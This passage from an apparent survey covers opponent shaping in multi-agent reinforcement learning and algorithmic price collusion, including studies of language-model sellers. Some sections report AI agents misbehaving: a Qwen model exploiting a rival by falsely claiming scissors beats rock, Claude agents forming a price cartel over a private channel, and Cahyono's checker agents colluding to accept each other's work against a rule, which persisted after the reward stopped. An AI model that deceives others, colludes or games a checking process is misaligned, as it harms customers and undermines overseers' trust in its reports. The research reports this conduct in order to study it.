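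COALA-PG agents are not told whether they face a naive learner or another shaper. They must infer this from the record of play while their network's weights stay fixed, which is called in-context inference. In a 2026 study, Marissa Weis and colleagues relied on this ability alone. They trained sequence models against many kinds of co-player, so the agents learned to adapt within an episode. Each agent could then shape its co-player's adaptation, without needing a separate class of naive learners that update between episodes. Agents that adapt can be extorted, but when both tried to shape each other, they learned to cooperate.

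### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in an ordinary policy gradient. The change uses each agent's advantage, A = Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average prospects in that state. The derivation assumes that agents learn to maximise their return and that the co-player chooses actions with higher Q-values more often:

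π₂(b | s) ∝ exp(β Q₂(s, b)).

Agent 1 can influence these choices because the co-player's future return depends partly on what agent 1 does. The derivation has four steps:

1. Include the co-player's policy in agent 1's gradient: ∇V₁ = E Σ γᵗ A₁(t) [ ∇log π₁(a_t | s_t) + ∇log π₂(b_t | s_t) ]. All gradients are with respect to agent 1's parameters.
2. Replace ∇log π₂ with β ∇Q₂(s_t, b_t), using the assumption above and ignoring the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
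3. Write ∇Q₂(s_t, b_t) as a policy gradient. It is the expected sum, over later steps k, of γ^(k−t) A₂(k) ∇log π₁(a_k | s_k).
4. Collect everything that multiplies the gradient for the same action by agent 1.

Agent 1 then trains with this advantage in place of its own:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A₁(k) ] A₂(t).

The sum includes agent 1's past advantages because agent 1's current action affects the payoff from the co-player's earlier actions. If the co-player helped agent 1, a kind response makes that help more rewarding, so the co-player learns to repeat it.

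For example, let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and suppose agent 1's only earlier advantage was +2, one step ago. The sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Agent 1 now tries an action that gains it 1 but harms the co-player, with A₂ = −2. Its adjusted advantage is

1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × (−2) = −2.24,

so training makes the action less likely, even though it paid. The next table compares this with a past advantage of −2, and with an action that costs agent 1 one point but helps the co-player.

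| Agent 1's past advantage | Gains 1, harms the co-player by 2 | Costs 1, helps the co-player by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2.24 | 2.24 |
| −2 | 4.24 | −4.24 |

Agent 1 learns to return favours and punish harm. Duque and colleagues found that agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that LOLA's update can take a form similar to Advantage Alignment's under certain conditions, which helps explain why both methods lead to reciprocity. The added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment can affect which equilibrium agents reach but won't move them out of a bad one, such as constant mutual defection.

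*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which replaces A₂(t) with the sum of all the co-players' current advantages. The method can then run on top of PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, with continuous actions and partial observations. But the formula doesn't distinguish between co-players. If one of them has cheated the agent, the added term equally favours actions that hurt the cheater and actions that hurt the others.

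### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models have learned from human writing and often start out fairly cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this survives reinforcement learning. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- Repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't name the game.
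- Split No-Comm, where players divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants, and the game divides them in proportion if the requests exceed the supply.
- Trust-and-Split, where players divide ten coins. Each gets a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes each coin worth 10 instead of 1. The players exchange one message each before making their requests, and see both hands afterwards.

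In Trust-and-Split, two players who always ask for everything get five coins each. That is worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give every coin to the player who values it more, they average 50.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each game's return with the average of similar games. Each model maximised its own reward in self-play. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games, although some Qwen models did better for a while in the two splitting games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

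They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, with eight runs per game. In about half the games, the model played against an older version of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with agents that always cooperated, and defected against defectors after losing the first round. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games.

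| First player, second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative players followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were trained models: the greedy players were trained on their own reward and the cooperative players on the sum of both players' rewards. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned joint rewards well above those of greedy play and lost little to greedy opponents. They also exploited unconditional cooperators, so they hadn't learned to be fair.

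A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beats rock, so it should get more coins. GPT-5 nano was exploitable too, though they tested it in only one run. When the fixed player was an Advantage Alignment agent, new learners found that cooperating gave them the highest reward.

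Training was not fully reliable. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues removed the older versions of the model from training, the average reward in Split No-Comm fell to 82.7, about the greedy level. Removing the Advantage Alignment term led to greedy play in all three games. They tried Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the settings used for Qwen, and all three runs ended in malformed text. Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

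### Shaping as extortion

An agent that can teach others to cooperate can also teach them to accept a bad deal. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how a player can do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the extorter cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
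| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The co-player's best response is to cooperate every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the co-player averages about 1.91 and the extorter about 3.73. The co-player still does better than it would by constantly defecting, which would earn it only 1.

Meulemans and colleagues found that shapers learn similar policies against naive learners, even when the shapers start out always defecting. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports stronger exploitation with language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaper a prompt with the last round's actions and a running count of each outcome, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The co-player updates its model after every 20-round episode, but the shaper updates only after five episodes,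 so the shaper's reward depends on how the co-player has changed.

Both agents used the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners got 1 each, while a shaper got 3.96 and its naive co-player got 0.10. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep the co-player cooperating, then gradually stopped. The co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not learned a best response. It did worse than it would have under Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves the co-player better off than mutual defection.

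An agent shapes other learners to increase its own reward, so whether they benefit depends on the game and on what the shaper is rewarded for. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by exploiting a co-player who hunts stag, ShapeLLM raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6, the shaper taught its co-player to cooperate, and the co-player got 2.86.

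### A learned update rule

LOLA and Advantage Alignment use update rules that researchers derived by hand. Lee and colleagues' 2026 method, DUOS, learns its update rule. After each 20-round match, a neural network takes as input the agent's payoff table and its record of the match, which contains the states, both players' actions and the agent's rewards. The network outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's chance of cooperating in each of the five situations that a policy distinguishes. It never receives the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule.

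Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximise the agent's average return over a "lifetime" of 100 matches that began with a random policy. At first, 40% of the training weight was on self-play, 40% on naive learners, and 10% each on constant cooperators and defectors. They then repeatedly trained new opponents to exploit the rule and added them to the mixture, as in policy-space response oracles.

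In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds against a naive learner, which cooperated in 93%. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in nearly all of the final rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches against naive learners with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match, the learners cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so their earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy.

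DUOS ranked first in a tournament covering five games. Scores in each game ran from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
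| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The ranking includes only these four methods because the others did not play every game. DUOS won outright only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it had the highest average even though it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. Its results in chicken and the stag hunt are more impressive than they look, because it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In Coin Game it did not shape its co-player's learning, because its rule could only scale an ordinary policy gradient up or down and learned to leave the gradient almost unchanged.

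The tournament also doesn't show how DUOS compares with Advantage Alignment, because Lee and colleagues left that method out. They had failed to reproduce its published prisoner's dilemma result in any of six runs. Piche and colleagues got it to work with language models, but their team included several of its inventors.

### When everyone tries to shape

Two copies of the extorter described above would eventually both defect in the same round, then never cooperate again and earn 1 each per round. Lee and colleagues' tournament had a similar result in the game of chicken. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained against naive learners, which learn to give way. When they met each other, neither gave way, and they averaged 0.26 and 0.06 per round. If both had given way, they would have earned 3 each.

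But a shaper can have a reason to cooperate with an extorter. An extorter rewards its co-player for cooperating more, and a co-player that can shape in return can push for better terms. If the co-player refuses to cooperate, it loses about 0.91 per round, but the extorter loses about 2.73. Meulemans and colleagues first trained two agents to extort naive learners, then let them train against each other, and both became cooperative.

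Whether shapers learn to cooperate also depends on which agents they train with. In experiments, groups made up only of shapers kept defecting against each other, while groups that also included naive learners learned to cooperate. The shapers updated only after many episodes, so they never saw each other learn and could not discover that reciprocating would change anyone's behaviour. Training with naive learners let them discover this, and training with other shapers discouraged them from relying on extortion.

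Meulemans and colleagues use the same argument to explain why LOLA agents can do worse when they look further ahead. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy, but the real co-player is also trying to shape the agent's learning. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real co-player. After 20 updates, the imagined learner has become much easier to influence than the real one, so both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

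### What each method needs to know

Some of these methods produce a policy or rule that can work without further information about the co-player, while others need that information at every update.

| Method | To learn how to shape | When playing a new co-player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | The co-player's parameters or a model of its policy, both players' payoffs, and an assumed learning rule | The same, for as long as it keeps learning |
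| M-FOS | Practice against co-players that learn | The co-player's current policy in simple matrix games; both players' rewards in Coin Game |
| SHAPER and COALA-PG | Practice against co-players that learn | Its own observations, remembered across episodes |
| Advantage Alignment | The co-players' advantages, which depend on their rewards | Its own observations, if it has stopped learning |
| ShapeLLM | Practice against a co-player that learns | Both players' past actions |
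| DUOS | Practice against simulated co-players, with exact returns in the matrix games | Its own payoffs and rewards, and in matrix games both players' actions |

A company that trains all the agents in a simulator can provide everything in the middle column. A shop facing a live rival could not keep training with Advantage Alignment unless it estimated the rival's profits. It could use a policy trained in advance with SHAPER or COALA-PG, or a DUOS rule, but only if the simulated co-players learned in roughly the same way as the real rival. DUOS worked despite some difference, since the naive learner in the tournament learned faster than any used in training.

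## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

The two kettle shops from the first section both gain from high prices, and each gains by undercutting the other. Economists who test pricing algorithms usually simulate such shops with this demand formula:

q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [ Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

Here q_i is the share of customers who buy from shop i, p_i is its price, and the sum runs over all the shops. The number a is the product's quality, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and a smaller μ makes customers more likely to switch to a cheaper shop. Each shop's profit is (p_i − c) q_i, where c is its cost per item. The usual settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and c = 1.

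With two shops, the competitive price is 1.473. If both charge it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which gives the highest joint profit, is 1.925.

| Price of shop 1 | Price of shop 2 | Profit of shop 1 | Profit of shop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The second row shows the most profitable price cut when the rival charges the monopoly price. This cut makes high prices unstable if the shops meet only once, but grim trigger can sustain high prices in repeated play at discount factors above about 0.39.

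Researchers measure the result with a collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Some compute it from profits and others from prices, and the two versions can differ a lot. If both shops charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is 0.87, because profits change little near the monopoly price.

### The first experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners set prices in this market. Each could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each learner had a table of 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor was 0.95.

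In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15, and the chance of trying a random price in period t was exp(−0.000004t), or 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training stopped once neither learner's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. The learners had no information about demand and no way to communicate.

Over 1,000 runs, the average profit index was 0.85. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning and exploration rates, and fell to 0.64 with three shops and 0.56 with four.

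High profits alone do not prove collusion, because two algorithms that never discovered the benefit of undercutting would also keep their prices high. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for a scheme of reward and punishment. After training, they forced one algorithm to make the most profitable one-period price cut, then let both follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival's price fell to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm that cut its price first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. The pattern resembles Abreu's plans, in which a short punishment leads back to cooperation.

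They had two other reasons to see this as punishment. After a small forced cut, both prices fell even further in the next period, which would be odd if the system were simply drifting back to where it had been. Prices were also much lower when punishment could not work. Algorithms with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits, and when the discount factor was 0.35, the profit index was only 0.16. (It rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

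### Is the price war a punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, each trained for two million periods. The average price was about 1.775, a price index of 0.668. They then froze the policies and forced one learner to make the same one-period price cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found.

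They went on to test whether the agents were really punishing each other:

- **A forced price rise.** When one shop raised its price to the monopoly level for one period, the rival responded as it had to a cut. Its price fell in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, before both prices returned to their usual level. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response in this market.
- **A rival that does punish.** Each agent faced a grim-trigger opponent that started by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and set off a permanent price war.
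- **Other starting prices.** Two frozen policies turn each pair of prices into one definite next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states led to the same final prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned to normal after any disturbance.
- **The best deviation.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable policy against each frozen partner. On average, switching to it would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5%.

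Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a valid punishment scheme can respond to any departure from the plan, so the price-rise test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The last test is stronger evidence. The price war usually makes a single price cut unprofitable if the shop then returns to its old policy, but a shop could still gain from the best deviation, which is to plan its later prices around the rival's reaction.

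This conflicts with the original study, which found that both algorithms played a best response in about half of the runs and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation covered only one-step improvements and so missed longer plans. They also trained their algorithms differently, for a fixed length and with a reset every 10,000 steps. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to say how large the gain usually is in fully trained agents.

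Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try profitable deviations. As exploration fades, the agents visit only a small set of prices, and their Q-values for other prices remain inaccurate. This would be a self-confirming equilibrium, in which wrong beliefs survive because no agent tests them. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a discount factor of 0.95 and one period of memory throughout, so their results do not explain why prices fell so much in Calvano and colleagues' experiments when the agents were short-sighted or had no memory. That fall is still some of the best evidence that punishment helps keep prices high.

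### Other explanations for high prices

Algorithms that cannot punish can also keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed Q-learners that do not condition on past play, and described a process they call spontaneous coupling. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it works roughly as follows if the agents care only about immediate rewards:

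1. Both agents cooperate, so each estimates that cooperating is worth about 3.
2. An agent occasionally defects at random and gets 5, which raises its estimate for defecting. Eventually it starts to defect regularly.
3. The other agent soon defects too. Both now get 1, so their estimates for defecting fall.
4. The first agent rarely cooperates during this time, so its estimate for cooperating remains close to 3. Once defecting looks worse than that, it goes back to cooperating, and the other agent tends to switch at nearly the same time.

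The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. They end up cooperating most of the time without any threat. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this cooperation does not arise if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. These algorithms learn to avoid dominated actions, such as cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

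Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found a similar effect in simulations of short-sighted pricing algorithms. Prices stayed high when an algorithm updated only the value of the price it had just charged, but fell to the competitive level when it also worked out what every other price would have earned. On this account, prices stay high because the algorithm doesn't learn what it would have earned at other prices.

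Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that the two groups had studied algorithms that explore in different ways. An algorithm with very high initial estimates tries each price in turn, because each price at first earns less than estimated. They call this mechanical exploration and accept that it can produce high prices without real collusion. They maintain that algorithms that explore at random, like their own, learn genuinely collusive strategies. As evidence, they again cite the algorithms' response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor.

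Den Boer and colleagues objected to the first kind of evidence. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Den Boer's team showed that policies which are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme can produce the same price war and recovery, and can even make the forced cut unprofitable. A proper test would have to check every possible deviation, which Den Boer's team did for a market with two prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for 15 prices by calculating best responses, and found that in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have gained by changing its policy.

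The reason prices are high matters legally because competition law generally targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and concerted practices. Firms can therefore charge high prices lawfully if each sets its price independently. Algorithms that punish price cuts would behave like members of a cartel, but it would still be unclear whether anyone had agreed to anything. If prices are high only because the algorithms explore poorly, their behaviour resembles an agreement even less, although customers pay just as much. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with a human manager. Such a test would be useful only if it could distinguish punishment from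 other causes of high prices.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

A shop that trains its pricing algorithm in a simulator will use it against rivals that trained elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues tested this situation by pairing algorithms from separate training runs, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the algorithms adapted. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original training time, but the index ended somewhat below its original level.

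In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran a re-matching test with learning turned off, in a version of the market with 20 prices. Agents whose training had differed only in its random seed returned to roughly competitive pricing when paired with each other, because each had overfitted its policy to its training partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their own frozen agents in 2,000 random pairings. The price index fell from 0.669 with the training partner to 0.134 with a new one. If both agents charged the average price in these pairings, the profit index would be about 0.22, close to what Calvano and colleagues found just after re-matching.

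Pairing agents that had learned to charge the same price with their original partners did not help, as the index was still only 0.138. The agents had only that price in common, so any small difference sent them into states where their policies were incompatible.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion could survive re-matching in some settings if each agent observed only its own last price. This forced the agents to learn simpler patterns that also worked with rivals they had not trained with. An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so high prices did not depend on a threat of punishment here either. The researchers therefore worry less about algorithms colluding by chance than about firms coordinating on how to design them. Such coordination could also leave evidence of an agreement.

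### Could this happen in a real market?

Training is the first obstacle. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 24 years if prices change every 15 minutes. Training in a simulator avoids this wait, but the algorithms then have to adapt to rivals they have not trained against. If adapting takes 40,000 periods, the shops would earn less for about 14 months at the same rate of price changes.

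Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose collusive algorithms if they had only a limited time to use them. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting policies into three groups:

- less colluding policies, which did not achieve high profits with their training partner;
- colluding policies, which did, but which a best-responding rival could exploit;
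- robustly colluding policies, which also earned well against a best-responding rival.

Each firm either chose a group of policies and a learning rate or started from a random policy. If the firm chose a group, the simulation drew a policy from it. The firm's policy then played 10,000 periods against an opponent it had not faced before, which is about three months if firms set a price every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues used the average profits from each combination of choices as the payoffs in an empirical game and computed the game's equilibria.

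When both firms had a cost of 1, the game had an equilibrium in which both chose an exploitable colluding policy with a high learning rate, giving a profit index of about 0.7. A second equilibrium, which mixed this policy with robustly colluding ones, reached about 0.5. Collusion can therefore be a sensible choice even with strangers and a short horizon. However, when firms could also choose policies with lower initial Q-values, which amount to expecting less cooperation, the equilibrium moved towards more cautious policies and collusion fell.

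Collusion also disappeared when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The cheaper firm did better with less collusive policies because it could profitably undercut its rival. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit index of 0.76 even when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and did not let them choose another. Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows the other's cost, which real firms may not know. Like Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they found no evidence of credible threats between their trained policies.

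Firms may also have a reason to choose slow learners. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient learners that always end up at the competitive price in a prisoner's dilemma. In its example, a firm that cuts its price gains 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so a firm that learns to cut quickly gives its rival a stronger reason to cut too. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm's best rate is about 0.91, because slower learning prolongs the period of high prices. The paper proves that both firms can choose moderate rates in equilibrium under some conditions, one of which is that cutting gains more against a low price. With the demand formula above, this condition holds if the firms can charge only 1.473 or 1.925, since cutting gains about 0.03 against the high price and 0.10 against the low one. Customers could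 therefore pay high prices for a long time even if the algorithms never learn to collude.

Faster algorithms could shorten training. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studies two deep reinforcement learners that set prices on a continuous scale. They use soft actor-critic, which updates its estimates for nearby prices together and learns where exploring is most useful. After 50,000 periods, the profit index averaged about 0.3 over 100 runs, ranging from 0.1 to 0.6. At one price an hour, this training would take almost six years, compared with about a century for the Q-learners.

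The evidence that these learners collude is mixed. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in those cases Frick saw price wars like the ones in the original experiment. However, 41% of such cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so an unprofitable cut is not a clear sign of collusion. Setting prices at random would produce a profit index of about 0.4, more than the learners' average. Frick mentions that PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier, passed 0.8 in around 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever the rival did, which a rival could easily exploit.

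The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied how margins changed as stations adopted pricing algorithms. According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors had both adopted them, but did not change significantly when only one had. This makes it less likely that the software only helped each station price better on its own. The increase took a couple of years, which would fit the algorithms learning gradually.

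We cannot tell from sales data what the algorithms had learned, however, because the data include no experiments with forced price cuts or frozen policies. The stations might have been punishing each other, or their algorithms might have failed to discover profitable cuts. Prices can also rise for reasons other than learning. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that prices can rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. The German evidence therefore supports the concern about higher prices more strongly than any one explanation for them.

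### Sellers built on language models

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, cited by Lee, GPT-4 agents were told only to maximise long-run profit, and they soon charged more than the competitive price in the two-shop market. Small changes to the wording of the prompt affected how much they charged.

Lee tested what happens when sellers use different language models. Four firms sold in a market with the same demand formula, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each firm used a low-cost model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the lowest level. Each model received the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could write short notes to itself, but could not communicate with the others. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds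 for each of 11 combinations and measured the last 50 rounds. The table shows eight of the combinations.

| Firms in the market | Profit index | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
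| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low profit index did not always mean competition. The GPT firms usually drifted to prices so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. In four of the Gemini markets, all the firms kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

Mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 when all four firms used the same model, but the difference was not statistically significant, so mixed markets were not reliably more competitive. Lee suggests that Gemini raised prices in mixed markets because it started with high prices and settled on high prices. But no mixed market differed significantly from the corresponding single-model markets after correcting for the seven comparisons, so the effect of any particular mixture is uncertain.

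In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. It tended to price slightly higher than the others, which sold more. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. As with the Q-learners, high prices did not depend on consistent retaliation. The models' notes often mentioned stability and cooperation, but Lee warns that they may not show why a model chose its price.

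Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight Claude agents, each told to maximise its own profit and each paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This is an explicit cartel, and the messages would be evidence of an agreement. Without a channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not give the prices. Strong competition between sellers with the same costs would also be expected to produce identical prices, so the result is hard to judge without knowing how high the prices were.

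Language models that have begun to collude may continue after the original incentive is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this in a game about checking work rather than setting prices. Two agents each check a piece of code, then accept or reject the other's result. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the partner's complete record, but the message channel is too small to send one, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But accepting usually earns a higher reward, because agents get points for judging correctly whether the partner did the task right. Cahyono counts an episode as collusion if both agents accept.

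Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models when collusion had formed, then continued each history under different conditions. The first three rows of the table show the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted. The last two rows show how many runs returned to collusion within five episodes while the reward continued.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
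|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents are told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both agents replaced | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

If the reward had stopped, a replacement agent never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. The frozen Q-learners, by contrast, almost entirely stopped colluding when paired with an unfamiliar agent. The language models had learned from their history that a summary was good enough, and what they had learned did not depend on the partner.

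The result may not carry over to prices. These agents colluded by ignoring a rule they had no way to satisfy. When Cahyono enlarged the channel so that complete records fitted, they resumed proper checks and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work. Pricing has no comparable obstacle that could be removed. Cahyono also tried a two-seller pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, but new agents did not price competitively at the start, so he could not tell whether high prices persisted because of earlier collusion or because the model would have charged them anyway.

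## What happens when learning agents trade goods and securities?

Suppose two traders discover that a share priced at $100 is worth $101. Both can profit by buying it for less than $101, but their buying pushes the price up and reveals what they know. Like the kettle shops, both would gain from restraint, but each is tempted to buy a lot while the other buys little. Unlike a shop, which can see its rival's price, a trader usually sees only a market price that reflects everyone's orders, including those of people who know nothing about the share.

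### The Kyle market

The standard model of trading on private information comes from a 1985 paper by the economist Albert Kyle. It has three participants:

- An informed trader knows what the asset will turn out to be worth.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- A market maker sees only the total of all orders, then sets a price and fills them.

A large total might reflect good news or just noise, so the market maker moves the price only part of the way:

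p = v̄ + λy.

Here v̄ is the value that people without the news expect, y is the total order, and λ is the price impact of each unit. If the asset is worth v, an informed trader who buys x units expects to earn x(v − v̄ − λx). This profit is highest at x = (v − v̄)/2λ, which moves the average price halfway from v̄ to v. With λ = 0.002, the trader buys 250 shares worth $101 each, raises the average price to $100.50 and earns $125 on average. When there is more noise, the total order reveals less about v, so the market maker lowers λ and the informed trader can buy more.

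Two informed traders do best jointly if each buys 125, half of the 250, but in the one-shot Nash equilibrium each buys 167.

| Orders | Average price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 and 125 | $100.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| 167 and 125 | $100.58 | $69.40 | $52.10 |
| 167 and 167 | $100.67 | $55.60 | $55.60 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which holding back counts as cooperating. But the traders' cooperation harms everyone else, because the price stays further from the true value.

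### Putting learners in the market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learners. In each period, the learners trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and everyone finds out its value at the end.

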